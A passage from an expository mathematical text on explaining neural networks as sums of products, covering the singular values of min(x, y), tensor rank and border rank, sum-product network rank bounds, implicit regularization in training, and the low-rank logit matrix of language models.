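The number of terms needed depends on how quickly the singular values fall. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal bins, and let f be 1 when x and y fall in the same bin and 0 otherwise. All n singular values equal 1/n, so R terms account for R/n of the mean square of f. Neuman proves that no fixed number of terms is enough to approximate every square-integrable function.

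### Singular values of min(x, y)

With x and y spread evenly between 0 and 1, min(x, y) treats its inputs alike, and its decomposition uses the same functions for both. Each function u and its singular value σ satisfy

σ·u(x) = average over y of min(x, y)·u(y) = ∫₀ˣ y·u(y) dy + x·∫ₓ¹ u(y) dy

Setting x = 0 gives u(0) = 0. Differentiating once gives σ·u′(x) = ∫ₓ¹ u(y) dy, so u′(1) = 0. Differentiating again gives σ·u″ = −u, whose solutions are sine waves. The two end conditions allow only sin((2k − 1)πx/2) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with singular values

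σk = 4/((2k − 1)²π²)

The squares of these add up to 1/6, which is the average of min(x, y)², so none are missing. After scaling each sine to a mean square of 1, the first term is

(8/π²) · sin(πx/2) · sin(πy/2)

This single product accounts for 98.6 percent of the mean square and 95.7 percent of the variance. The function has infinite rank, but on average it is very nearly one product. The best additive explanation, which uses two curves and a constant, accounts for only 80 percent of the variance.

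The two percentages come from the same mean squared error, about 0.0024. Dividing it by the average of f², which is 1/6, compares the term's error with that of always predicting 0. Dividing it by the variance, 1/18, compares it with the error of always predicting the average output. The second comparison is stricter because predicting 1/3 everywhere already accounts for two thirds of the mean square. If the network added 10 to every output, a constant would account for more than 99.9 percent of the mean square without describing any effect of either input. Shares of squared singular values are shares of the mean square unless the analyst subtracts the mean first, so they can be much higher than the share of variance explained.

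The product does less well when judged by its largest error. At (1, 1), the network outputs 1 and the product gives 8/π², or about 0.81, an error of 0.19. Adding terms reduces the maximum error, but slowly.

| Terms | Variance explained | Root mean squared error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.049 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.002 | 0.020 |

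The maximum error is always at (1, 1), where every sine is 1 or −1 and every omitted term takes its largest positive value. With R terms, the maximum error shrinks roughly as 1/R and the root mean squared error roughly as 1/R^1.5. The maximum is about four times the root mean squared error with one term and about eleven times with ten.

The product can also misstate an input's effect. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the network outputs y, so a small change in x has no effect, but the single product rises by 0.41 per unit of x. A reader would conclude that increasing x raises the output, which is true of min(x, y) on average but false at that point.

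### The best fit for the largest error

The Eckart–Young theorem covers mean squared error but not maximum error. Budzinskiy (2023), in *On the distance to low-rank matrices in the maximum norm*, explains that the classical theorems apply to measures of size that stay the same when a table is multiplied by a rotation. The sum of squared entries stays the same, but the largest entry can change. For example, rotating the two-by-two table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

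For min(x, y), the best single product under each criterion is different. Consider

g(x, y) = √(x − 1/9) · √(y − 1/9)

with g = 0 if either input is below 1/9. Its maximum error is 1/9, or 0.111, compared with 0.189 for the sine product. However, it explains only 93.4 percent of the variance, compared with 95.7.

No single product u(x)·v(y) has a maximum error below 1/9. For any such product, multiplying its values at (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1) gives the same result as multiplying its values at (1/3, 1) and (1, 1/3), because both equal u(1/3)·u(1)·v(1/3)·v(1). The network gives 1 at (1, 1) and 1/3 at the other three points. If the maximum error were below 1/9, the product's values at (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1) would be above 2/9 and 8/9, so they would multiply to more than 16/81. Its values at the other two points would be positive but below 4/9, so they would multiply to less than 16/81, and the two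 results could not be equal.

At these four points, g is off by exactly 1/9, too low at two and too high at the other two. In a classical theorem of Chebyshev, errors of equal size and alternating sign also characterize the best polynomial fit, and *Accelerated alternating minimization algorithm for low-rank approximations in the Chebyshev norm* (2024) uses a similar criterion for low-rank tables. Finding the best fit is usually much harder than it was here. Budzinskiy notes that the problem is NP-hard even for one term, so nobody expects a fast method that works on every large table. *On the optimal rank-1 approximation of matrices in the Chebyshev norm* (Morozov, Smirnov and Zamarashkin, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds the best single product for tables of moderate size.

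The two criteria can also require very different numbers of terms. Sampling the same-bin function once per bin gives the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a million bins, reducing the root mean squared error to a tenth of the matrix's root mean square takes at least 990,000 terms. Budzinskiy quotes a theorem that guarantees about 13,800 terms are enough to bring every entry within 0.1 of its true value. The identity matrix lists the inner products of a million perpendicular unit vectors, and a space with about 13,800 dimensions can contain a million unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular. The inner products of those vectors form a matrix that is close to the identity in every entry and has rank at most about 13,800.

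This result is weaker than it sounds, because by the Eckart–Young theorem 13,800 terms can account for at most 1.4 percent of the identity matrix's mean square. Almost all of the matrix's entries are zero, and the squares of small errors in those entries can add up to more than the squares of the nonzero entries. *On the algorithm of best approximation by low rank matrices* (Morozov, Zamarashkin and Tyrtyshnikov, 2022) gives a method for finding such approximations when the singular values fall slowly or not at all. Whether such an approximation is a useful explanation depends on whether an error of 0.1 matters to the reader.

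Smooth functions can more reliably be approximated by a sum of a few products. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, considers functions whose repeated derivatives in y grow no faster than powers of a constant M. If each group is a single input, x or y, between −1 and 1, the first R terms of the Taylor series in y are a sum of R products. Once R exceeds about 7.4M, each further term divides the bound on the maximum error by about 2.7. This kind of guarantee doesn't apply to min(x, y), because it has a crease at x = y.

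The guarantee also weakens quickly as the groups grow. For five inputs in each group and M = 1, the same argument requires about 750,000 terms. Madeleine Udell and Alex Townsend had claimed in 2019 that the number of terms needn't depend on the number of inputs, but Budzinskiy found that the constants in their bound depend on it steeply. He proves bounds that avoid this dependence for narrower classes, such as smooth functions of the inner product of x and y. Even for the inner product itself, with a tolerance of 0.1, his bound is 21,713 terms for a table with 100,000 rows and columns, and it rises only to 38,291 for a billion rows and columns. This is useful for compressing data, but an explanation with that many terms is too long for a person to read.

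## Tensor rank: product terms for three or more inputs

A two-group term is only as easy to understand as its factors, and a factor that depends on everything about an applicant may be as hard to understand as the original network. The factors can be plotted as curves again only if each input has its own group. The explanation is still a sum of products, now with one factor per input, but several of the results for two groups no longer hold.

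### From two groups to many

If each of d inputs takes finitely many values, the outputs of f form a d-dimensional table, called a tensor. Its tensor rank is the smallest number of products of one-input functions that add up to it at every entry. *Tensor decompositions and algorithms, with applications to tensor learning* (Bottega Diniz, 2019) points out that every finite table has a finite rank. One product can reproduce a single entry and equal zero everywhere else, so one product per entry is enough.

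For inputs that vary continuously, the sum has to match f at every point, and finite tables again determine the answer. Neuman's recipe for two groups, with x1 in one group and all the other inputs in the other, gives

f(x1, rest) = a1(x1)·f(p1, rest) + … + aN(x1)·f(pN, rest)

where p1, …, pN are fixed values of x1. Repeating this for x2, x3 and so on leaves a formula that uses only one-input curves and the values of f on a finite grid. Any sum of R products that reproduces the grid therefore extends to a sum of R products that reproduces f, so the grid and the function have the same rank.

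Two-group ranks also bound the tensor rank. A product of d curves is a product of two functions however we split the inputs, so the tensor rank is at least the two-group rank of every split. It is at most the product of the ranks for splitting each single input from the rest, with the largest left out. If there are ten inputs and these ranks are all 2, the tensor rank is between 2 and 512. If any of them is infinite, the tensor rank is too. For example, min(x, y, z) on inputs between 0 and 1 has infinite tensor rank because setting z = 1 gives min(x, y), which has infinite rank.

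A function with infinite rank can still be approximated well. *S²-PINN* (2026), a paper about solving differential equations with sums of products, proves in its density theorem that, for three groups of variables, such sums can approximate any square-integrable function as closely as one likes in mean square.

With more than two inputs, the singular value decomposition is a poor guide. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2005) warn in *Algorithms for numerical analysis in high dimensions* that "essentially none of its theoretical properties hold". They choose an accuracy, then count the terms needed to reach it. That count is more useful for an explanation than the exact rank, and the two can be very different.

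### Parity

Let each of d inputs be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let f be their product x1·x2·…·xd. Computer scientists call this function parity, because it is +1 when an even number of the inputs are −1. It has rank 1, and every curve in its single term is a straight line. A reader can summarize it by saying that changing any one input flips the sign of the output.

In the ANOVA decomposition of the same function, every piece is zero except the one that involves all the inputs, which equals the whole function. Any piece that leaves out an input is computed from averages over that input, and these averages are zero. With ten inputs, the 1,023 zero pieces are the constant, the ten main effects, the 45 pairs and all larger groups of up to nine inputs.

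A function of rank 1 can also have many ANOVA pieces. The product (1 + x1)·…·(1 + xd) has rank 1, but multiplying it out gives 2^d nonzero pieces, or 1,024 for ten inputs. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp give a similar example, in which a sum of two products grows to 2^d products if every pair of curves must be either identical or orthogonal. Orthogonality makes ANOVA pieces easy to interpret, but it can also make a short formula very long.

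The rank also depends slightly on how the output is coded. If the inputs are bits b1, …, bd equal to 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, then f = 1/2 − (1 − 2b1)·…·(1 − 2bd)/2. This has rank 2, because the constant 1/2 needs its own term.

### The sine of a sum

The function sin(x1 + … + xd) shows how much the number of terms can depend on the way someone looks for them. Repeated use of the angle addition formulas gives 2^(d−1) products of sines and cosines, or 512 for ten inputs. With complex numbers, two products are enough:

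sin(x1 + … + xd) = [exp(ix1)·…·exp(ixd) − exp(−ix1)·…·exp(−ixd)] / 2i

The exponential turns a sum into a product, so any function of x1 + … + xd that is a sum of R exponentials needs at most R products. But complex-valued curves are hard to read. When Beylkin and Mohlenkamp ran a fitting program that allowed only real curves, it found a formula with d terms, which led them to a new trigonometric identity:

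sin(x1 + … + xd) = sum over j of sin(xj) · product over k ≠ j of sin(xk + αk − αj)/sin(αk − αj)

The angles α1, …, αd can be anything as long as no two differ by a multiple of π. With three inputs and the angles 0, π/3 and 2π/3, the right-hand side is 4/3 times

sin x · sin(y + π/3) · sin(z + 2π/3)
− sin(x − π/3) · sin y · sin(z + π/3)
+ sin(x − 2π/3) · sin(y − π/3) · sin z

No real formula has fewer than d terms. Suppose a real formula has R terms. We can replace each factor in the last input with the combination of sine and cosine that agrees with it at 0 and π/2. This doesn't change the sum, because f is also such a combination once the other inputs are fixed. Every real combination of sine and cosine is a shifted sine wave, so it is zero somewhere. Fixing the last input at a zero of one factor removes that factor's term and leaves the sine of the sum of the other d − 1 inputs and a constant,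 written with at most R − 1 products. Repeating this until one input remains removes at least d − 1 terms. The remaining function isn't zero, so it needs at least one more term, and R is at least d. The argument fails for complex curves because exp(ix) is never zero.

With two groups, switching from complex to real terms at most doubles their number. *On the numerical rank of radial basis function kernels in high dimension* (2017) proves this by writing the real part of a product of two factors as one real product minus another. The real part of a product of d factors expands into 2^(d−1) real products, which is why the same step gives far more terms than needed for the sine.

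Exponentials also help with functions of distance. Suppose f depends only on the distance r, where r² = x1² + … + xd², and a sum of R bell curves exp(−τr²) approximates it. Each bell curve is a product of d one-input bell curves, so this sum approximates f with R product terms. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp quote a bound for inverse powers of the distance in which the number of terms grows with the required relative accuracy and with how close to zero the distance can be, but not with the number of inputs.

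### A function with no best two-term fit

An additive explanation can have a surprisingly high rank. The function x + y + z, with each input between 0 and 1, is a sum of three products but can't be written as a sum of two. Suppose it could. Replacing each factor in z with the straight line through its values at 0 and 1 would leave the sum unchanged. At least one of these lines would have to slope, so it would reach zero at some z = c (possibly outside the range). At z = c, that line's product would be zero and the other product would equal x + y + c. But for any single product, the values at (x, y) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) multiply to the same number as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For x + y + c, the two results are c(c + 2) and (c + 1)², which always differ by 1. So the rank is 3, and the same argument shows that the sum of d inputs has rank d.

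Yet two products can get as close to x + y + z as we like:

[(1 + εx)(1 + εy)(1 + εz) − 1]/ε = x + y + z + ε(xy + xz + yz) + ε²xyz

As ε shrinks, the unwanted terms disappear. The border rank of a function is the smallest number of products whose sum can approximate it as closely as one likes, so the border rank of x + y + z is 2. (It isn't 1, because a limit of single products is a single product.) No approximation with two products is best, because any two products leave some error and a small enough ε leaves less.

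However, the two terms grow as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, their coefficients are 100 and −100, and the largest error is 0.0301, at the corner where all three inputs are 1. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp use a more accurate version that subtracts the product with −ε from the product with ε and divides by 2ε, which leaves an error of ε²xyz.

| ε | Coefficients, one-sided formula | Largest error | Coefficients, two-sided formula | Largest error |
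|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10 | 0.31 | ±5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | ±100 | 0.0301 | ±50 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | ±1,000 | 0.003001 | ±500 | 0.000001 |

De Silva and Lim prove in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that when sums of R products get closer and closer to a table whose rank is above R, their coefficients cannot stay bounded. Here every factor is scaled to length 1, so each term's size is given by a single coefficient. If the coefficients stayed bounded, some subsequence of the sums would converge term by term to a sum of R products, which is impossible because the table's rank is above R. At least two terms must grow and nearly cancel, since a single growing term would make the whole sum grow.

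For two products in three inputs, they also identify every function where this happens in the limit. Where the factors aren't zero, each of these functions is a single product multiplied by an additive function. The simplest case is x + y + z, where the product is 1.

The problem can persist when the table changes slightly. De Silva and Lim show that, for three-way tables with at least two values per input, there is a whole region of the space of tables where no table has a best two-term fit. A small enough change to a table inside that region therefore doesn't restore a best fit. No 2-by-2-by-2 table of rank 3 has a best two-term fit. Choosing a different measure of error doesn't restore a best fit in general, and it can't for x + y + z, where the error approaches zero under any measure.

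The 2-by-2-by-2 result applies to sin(x + y + z) when each input is spread evenly over a full period, because the function combines only two curves per input, sine and cosine. One product explains at most 25 percent of the variance, while three explain all of it. Two real products can explain any share below 75 percent but not 75 itself, and their cancelling terms grow larger as they approach that limit.

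### Reading terms that cancel

The one-sided formula with ε = 0.01 explains 99.97 percent of the variance of x + y + z with two terms, which is excellent by the usual scores. One term is the constant −100, and the other is 100 times the product of three curves that each rise from 1 to 1.01. All three curves would look flat on a plot whose axis starts at zero, although each input changes the output by about a third of its range.

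Small reading errors are also magnified. Someone who misreads each of the three curves by half a percent, all in the same direction, gets the first term wrong by about 1.5, half the output's range of 3. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp measure this risk with a condition number, which is the square root of the sum of the terms' squared sizes, divided by the size of the whole function. It is 1 for orthogonal terms and about 90 for these two. Sixteen-digit arithmetic is precise enough to handle a condition number of 90, but reading values off a plot is not.

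The size of a term is also a poor guide to its importance here. Deleting either term ruins the explanation, and the largest part of the formula is a constant that the other term almost completely cancels. Positive factors would not help on their own, because Liu and Hiabu's models subtract one product of positive curves from another, and the formula with ε = 0.01 has exactly that form.

How serious the cancellation is depends on the required accuracy. With ε = 0.1, the two-sided formula has coefficients of only ±5 and a largest error of 0.01, so it is readable, although three straight lines would be easier to read. Counting terms is therefore a poor way to compare explanations unless the sizes of the terms are also given.

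Bounding the size of the coefficients guarantees that a best fit exists for a finite table, by the same convergence argument. When no best fit exists, De Silva and Lim suggest accepting the limit of the approximations as a "weak solution". This is clearly better for an explanation, because the analyst would report x + y + z, which has one more product than the approximations but no terms that cancel.

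### Most tables have enormous rank

With ten inputs that each take ten possible values, the table has 10^10 entries. A product term consists of ten curves with ten values each, which makes 100 numbers, but nine are redundant because we can multiply one curve by a constant and divide another by it without changing the product. A sum of R products therefore has at most 91R adjustable numbers. If 91R is less than 10^10, the tables that such sums can produce have measure zero among all possible tables, so a table filled with random numbers from a continuous distribution needs at least about 1.1 × 10^8 terms with probability 1. No table needs more than 10^9 terms, because one product for each combination of values of the first nine inputs, with a curve in the tenth, is enough.

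The same count shows that almost every table with three inputs of n values each needs at least about n²/3 terms, whereas a table with two such inputs never needs more than n. Yet nobody has constructed an explicit family of three-input tables with rank proportional to n², as Thomas Karam explains in a case study for Oxford Mathematics. For two inputs, the identity matrix is a simple example of the highest possible rank.

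These counts are for random tables, so they don't show that a trained network's table has high rank. The loan network has about 275,000 weights and constants, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all tables with 10^10 entries, and those may have lower rank than random ones. But having few parameters doesn't guarantee a low rank. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network with two hidden neurons can compute min(x, y) as max(0, x) − max(0, x − y), and this function has infinite rank.

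Finding the rank of a particular table is also hard. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that computing tensor rank is NP-hard for tables of rational numbers, so a method that was fast on every table would also quickly solve many problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The rank of some tables is easy to find, as the examples show. But a good sum with ten terms may exist even when a fitting program fails to find one. The bounds from two-group ranks are easy to compute but can be far too low. For x1 + … + xd, every split into two groups gives a rank of 2, while the tensor rank is d.

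### When the terms are unique

Having more than two inputs does bring one large advantage. With two groups, the terms of an exact sum are never unique unless there is only one, since for example

u1·v1 + u2·v2 = (u1 + u2)·v1 + u2·(v2 − v1)

A reader who interprets u1 on the left would have to interpret u1 + u2 on the right, and the outputs give no basis for choosing between them. With three or more inputs, mixing terms this way usually breaks the product form, and the terms can be unique.

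In 1977, Joseph Kruskal gave the standard condition for the terms to be unique, meaning that any other sum of R products equal to the same function has the same terms, apart from their order and constants moved between factors. For each input, k is the largest number such that every set of k of its R curves is linearly independent. With three inputs and at least two terms, the terms are unique if the three values of k add up to at least 2R + 2. A later extension to d inputs requires a sum of at least 2R + d − 1.

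For two terms and three inputs, the condition requires that the two curves for each input not be multiples of each other. The complex formula for sin(x + y + z) meets this condition, so its two terms are the only possible pair. The real formula has three terms, so its k's would have to add up to 8. But all three curves for each input are combinations of sine and cosine, so each k is at most 2 and the total is at most 6. The terms of the real formula do vary, because every choice of the angles α gives another exact formula. The analyst could therefore have put a peak in one of the x curves almost anywhere.

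Kruskal's condition applies to sums that equal the function exactly, and explanations of networks are nearly always approximate. Consider the one-sided formula for x + y + z with ε = 0.01, and then with ε = −0.01:

100·(1 + 0.01x)(1 + 0.01y)(1 + 0.01z) − 100

100 − 100·(1 − 0.01x)(1 − 0.01y)(1 − 0.01z)

Each formula meets the condition, so its two terms are the only pair that produces exactly its outputs. The two formulas' outputs never differ by more than 0.06, and both are within 0.0301 of x + y + z. But all the curves rise in the first formula and fall in the second, and the constant changes from −100 to 100. So two almost identical functions can have opposite-looking terms, even when each function's terms are unique.

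The condition also does not cover longer sums or how a network computes its outputs. A network could produce the outputs of a unique sum of products without multiplying two numbers, as the two networks for xy did on the four corners.

### Other definitions of a simple function

Tensor rank is one of several ways to extend the rank of a table beyond two inputs. The two functions in this table show how much the choice among them affects which functions count as simple.

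| Notion | What counts as simple | x1 + … + xd | sin(x1 + … + xd), real curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor rank | Few products of one-input curves | d | d |
| Tucker rank | Few different curves for each input | 2 per input | 2 per input |
| Tensor-train rank | A chain of small matrices, one per input | 2 | 2 |
| Slice rank | Few products of one curve and any function of the other inputs | 2 | 2 |
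| Partition rank | Few products of any function of some inputs and any function of the rest | 2 | 2 |

A Tucker decomposition gives each input a short list of curves and takes a weighted sum of all the products that use one curve from each list. The length of each list is that input's rank against the rest, and de Silva and Lim show that a best fit exists for any choice of lengths. Ten inputs with two curves each need 20 curves and 1,024 weights. The curves are easy to read, but the table of weights is hard to read unless most of the weights are zero.

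A tensor train assigns a matrix of curves to each input and multiplies the matrices in order, starting with a single row and ending with a single column. Its ranks are the two-group ranks of the first k inputs against the rest. A person can read it by following a few running numbers from one input to the next, but only if those numbers mean something. For the sine, they are the sine and cosine of the total so far, and each new input's matrix rotates the pair by that input's angle. For x1 + … + xd, they are the total so far and the constant 1.

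The order of the inputs also matters for tensor trains. Let f depend on 20 inputs that are each +1 or −1, and let it be 1 if the second ten match the first ten in order and 0 otherwise. If each input is next to its partner, the chain never carries more than two running numbers. If the first ten all come before the second ten, it has to carry 1,024, one for each possible setting of the first ten. The tensor rank is 1,024 in either order, so a sum of products needs 1,024 terms to express a function that a person can describe in one sentence.

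According to Karam's case study, mathematicians introduced slice rank and partition rank in 2016 and 2017 for problems in combinatorics. Karam also notes that partition rank is never above slice rank, which is never above tensor rank. Slice rank and partition rank are the same for three inputs but can differ for four or more. Neuroscientists have since used slice rank to look for task-related patterns in neural recordings.

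A low slice rank is a weak guarantee of readability. The function min(x, y)·z has slice rank 1 and infinite tensor rank. Its complicated factor, min(x, y), has two inputs and would fit on a contour plot, but for a network with 22 inputs, the complicated factor could be a function of 21. Partition rank has the same problem. The terms can also be highly ambiguous. If one term is a(x)·b(y, z) and another is c(y)·d(x, z), we can add c(y)·e(z) to b and subtract a(x)·e(z) from d for any function e. This moves a(x)·c(y)·e(z) from the second term to the first without changing the sum.

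### Changing the coordinates first

Adding the inputs and taking the sine describes the sine of a sum much more briefly than any sum of products. Finding this description requires a new coordinate, the sum of the inputs, instead of more terms. *Direct Sum and Direct Product Decompositions of Multivariate Functions* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether some invertible linear change of coordinates turns a function into a sum, or a product, of functions of separate variables.

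The test first checks for redundant variables by counting how many of the function's partial derivatives are linearly independent. All the partial derivatives of sin(x1 + … + xd) are the same function, cos(x1 + … + xd), so a single coordinate is enough.

To find sums, the test uses the matrix H of second derivatives. A function is additive across two groups of variables exactly when every second derivative with respect to one variable from each group is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore look for constant matrices X such that H·X is symmetric at every point. The identity matrix always works, but if another nonzero X also works and equals its own square, the function splits, and the eigenvectors of X give the new coordinates. For products, the same procedure applies to log f, since the logarithm turns a product into a sum. In one example, a 19-term polynomial in six variables becomes a product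 of two quadratics, each in three new variables.

For xy, the matrix H has 0s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. A matrix X whose four entries all equal 1/2 meets the conditions. Its eigenvectors point along x = y and x = −y, and the corresponding split is

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

The best additive explanation in x and y explained none of the variance on the four corners, but an additive explanation in x + y and x − y is exact. It isn't unique, because xy equals [(x + ty)² − (x − ty)²]/(4t) for every nonzero t.

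The same coordinates work for the function with the crease:

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2

This function has infinite rank in the original coordinates but is a sum of two curves in the new ones. Huang and colleagues' test can't find this split because it fails on functions with creases, for the same reason the derivative test for two groups does. Running it only at points off the crease would wrongly indicate that min(x, y) is already additive in x and y.

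Smooth networks avoid this problem, but the test also requires an exact split, which training is unlikely to produce. The test looks for a single sum or a single product over separate variables, so it doesn't cover a sum of several products that share their inputs. The new coordinates also need explaining. Half the difference between two inputs is easy to understand, but a change of coordinates for the 22 inputs of the loan data could involve 484 numbers, with every curve describing a mixture of income, debts and 20 other quantities.

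## How many terms a neural network needs

The functions in the last two sections were simple enough to analyse by hand. A trained network isn't, and nobody can tell its rank just by looking at its weights. Theorems about families of networks suggest that some kinds almost always need an enormous number of product terms. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and it may tend to produce functions that need fewer.

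### Networks that add and multiply

The clearest theorem is about sum-product networks, in which some neurons take weighted sums of their inputs and others multiply their inputs. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, use these neurons to build an image classifier that applies the same M functions to each of N image patches. The shallow version has one hidden layer with Z channels. Each channel takes a weighted sum of the M functions at every patch and multiplies the N sums, and the output is a weighted sum of the channels. This is exactly the product form, with Z terms and one factor per patch.

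Each layer of the deep version multiplies only neighbouring groups of patches. The first hidden layer combines patches 1 and 2, patches 3 and 4, and so on, and takes weighted sums of the products for each pair. The next layer does the same with neighbouring pairs, and after log2 N layers a single group covers the whole image. In tensor terms, the shallow network is a CP decomposition (a sum of products) and the deep one is a hierarchical Tucker decomposition. Multiplying out the brackets turns the deep network into a shallow one, but the number of terms grows at every layer.

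Cohen and colleagues prove that this growth is almost always unavoidable. Let r be the smaller of M and the number of channels in the first layer. If the deep network's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 a sum of products needs at least r^(N/2) terms to equal the network's output exactly. With N = 64 patches, M = 10 functions per patch and ten channels in every layer, the network has about 12,600 weights after the first layer, but the sum needs at least 10^32 terms. Splitting the patches into pixels, so that each factor depends on one input, can raise this minimum but not lower it.

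The matching function from the previous section shows where the exponent comes from. If x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, then (1 + x1x2)/2 equals 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. Multiplying ten such factors tests ten pairs at once, which is easy for a deep sum-product network. Now put the first input of every pair in one group and the second in another. Each factor's table has rank 2, and multiplying functions of separate pairs multiplies their ranks, so the whole table has rank 2^10, which accounts for the 1,024 terms. (*Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) also uses two-group ranks as lower bounds.)

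In the general theorem, each of the N/2 pairs contributes a factor of r. This holds for almost all weights because the rank can drop only where certain determinants are zero. These determinants are polynomials in the weights, and a polynomial that is nonzero for one setting of the weights is nonzero for almost all settings.

Two terms can come as close as we like to x + y + z, which has rank 3. A sum with fewer terms than the theorem requires can't get arbitrarily close to its target, because the proof uses two-group ranks, and a limit of tables of rank at most R also has rank at most R. The error may still be small, though. If we change each factor in the matching function to the form 1 + 0.1·x1x2, the rank is still 1,024 and the theorem gives the same bound, but 11 terms (a constant and the ten products x1x2, x3x4 and so on) explain 95.6 percent of the variance. For the original matching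 function, no 11 terms account for more than 1.1 percent of the mean square.

### Networks built from max(0, z)

Ordinary image classifiers apply max(0, z) and then pool neighbouring values by taking their maximum or average. The theorem for sum-product networks doesn't cover these classifiers, but *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) analyses them under the assumption that only pooling combines different patches. With average pooling and one hidden layer, each patch then contributes to the output separately, so an additive explanation with one term per patch is exact.

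With max pooling and many layers, the number of terms needed depends on the weights. For some weights it is exponential in the number of patches, and Cohen and Shashua's example is again the matching function. Suppose each patch shows one of M patterns and the first layer has at least M channels. The network outputs M − 1 if every odd-numbered patch matches the patch after it, and M otherwise. For other weights a single product is enough, and random weights produce such easy cases with positive probability. (In the case used to prove this, the output depends on only one patch.) Cohen and Shashua argue that easy cases become rare as the layers get wider, and their simulations with eight patches support this, but they don't prove it.

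Even the hard case is easier than it looks, because with ten patterns and 16 patches, and all combinations equally likely, the constant 10 is correct for all but one in 100 million inputs, although it explains essentially none of the variance. For continuous inputs, the exact rank is often infinite, so the relevant measure is how quickly the error falls as terms are added.

### Why a trained network might need fewer

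The error can fall quickly as terms are added if the function is smooth. The exponential of xy has infinite rank, but for x and y between −1 and 1, the sum of the first five terms of its Taylor series is within 0.01 of it, and the sum of the first ten is within 0.0000004. Ten terms for min(x, y), which has a crease, still left a maximum error of 0.02. A network with smooth activation functions and moderate weights behaves more like the exponential, but large weights can make a smooth function almost as abrupt as a step. Smoothness also helps less when each group contains many inputs, as in Budzinskiy's bounds.

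Training itself might favour few terms. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, study a model that is already a sum of products and has far more terms than it needs. The model learns to fill in a table with three or more inputs from some of its entries. The factors in each product all start close to zero, and training reduces the error in steps so small that the researchers treat training as continuous.

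Define the size s of a term as the product of the lengths of its curves. If the N curves in each term start with equal lengths, then

ds/dt = N · γ · s^(2 − 2/N)

where γ measures how quickly the error would fall if the term grew. The exponent has a simple origin. Training keeps the lengths equal, so each curve has length s^(1/N). The output's sensitivity to one curve is proportional to the product of the other N − 1 lengths. That product enters twice, once in how fast gradient descent moves the curve and once in how much the move changes the term, which gives s^(2 − 2/N) for each of the N curves.

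Small terms therefore grow slowly and large ones quickly. Suppose there are three inputs, and two terms start at sizes 0.001 and 0.008 with the same constant γ. By the time the larger term takes off, the smaller one has only reached 0.008. In practice, the larger term then reduces the error driving both, so γ falls and the smaller term may never take off.

In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, only five of 1,000 available terms grew. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) had reported the same tendency, and found it stronger when training started closer to zero. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one standard loss function and under some technical conditions, starting close enough to zero keeps the model close to a single product for any chosen length of training.

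They then fitted sums of products to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard collections of small images, and needed a far lower rank than for random data. This result is encouraging, but it reflects the data more than any network someone might want to explain. An image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels is one entry in a table with 10,000 inputs, and realistic images occupy a tiny part of that table. A low-rank sum can match the labels of those images and take any values on the other entries.

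*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) extends the analysis to deep networks with polynomial activations, where training tends towards low ranks in the hierarchical decomposition instead. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a similar result for another notion of rank. But low hierarchical ranks don't guarantee a short sum of products, and the matching function is a counterexample. Training could therefore be strongly biased towards functions that suit the network's architecture and still produce one with no short explanation of this kind.

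### The logit matrix of a language model

A language model takes a text and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then converts the scores into probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges these scores in a table. Each row is a history, meaning the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future, meaning a possible continuation, with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the model's score for that token after the history and the future, minus the average score over all tokens. Language models have too many possible inputs to list, but researchers can sample part of the table.

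Each product term here is a function of the history times a function of the future and the token. The number of terms needed is therefore a two-group rank, which can be much lower than the number needed when each term has one factor per token.

If the future is empty, the rank is at most D, because the last layer computes each score as an inner product of D numbers for the text and D numbers for the token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that, to first order, one step of gradient descent changes this single-token table by a table of rank at most 2D, although the change that would reduce the loss fastest has a much higher rank.

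The limit does not apply to longer futures. Even if D were 1, the model would multiply one fixed list of token scores by a number that could depend on the text in any way. The table of those numbers, with a row for each history and a column for each future, could have any rank. A low rank for longer futures would therefore be an empirical finding about the trained model.

Golowich and colleagues sampled the table using 200-character passages, taken from Wikipedia in the main experiments. They cut each passage at a random point at least 50 characters in, then kept the first part of some passages as histories and the last part of others as futures, up to 10,000 of each. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the complete table would have about 10^13 entries, so they kept only the 50 most probable tokens after each future on its own, which left about 5 billion entries. Keeping 200 tokens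 or choosing 50 at random gave similar results.

The team tested five trained models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, each with 1 to 7 billion weights. They repeated the measurements on one model with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web text. The histories and futures come from different passages, so almost all of the 100 million combinations join unrelated pieces of text, and the averages mostly describe text that nobody would write.

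### How low the rank is

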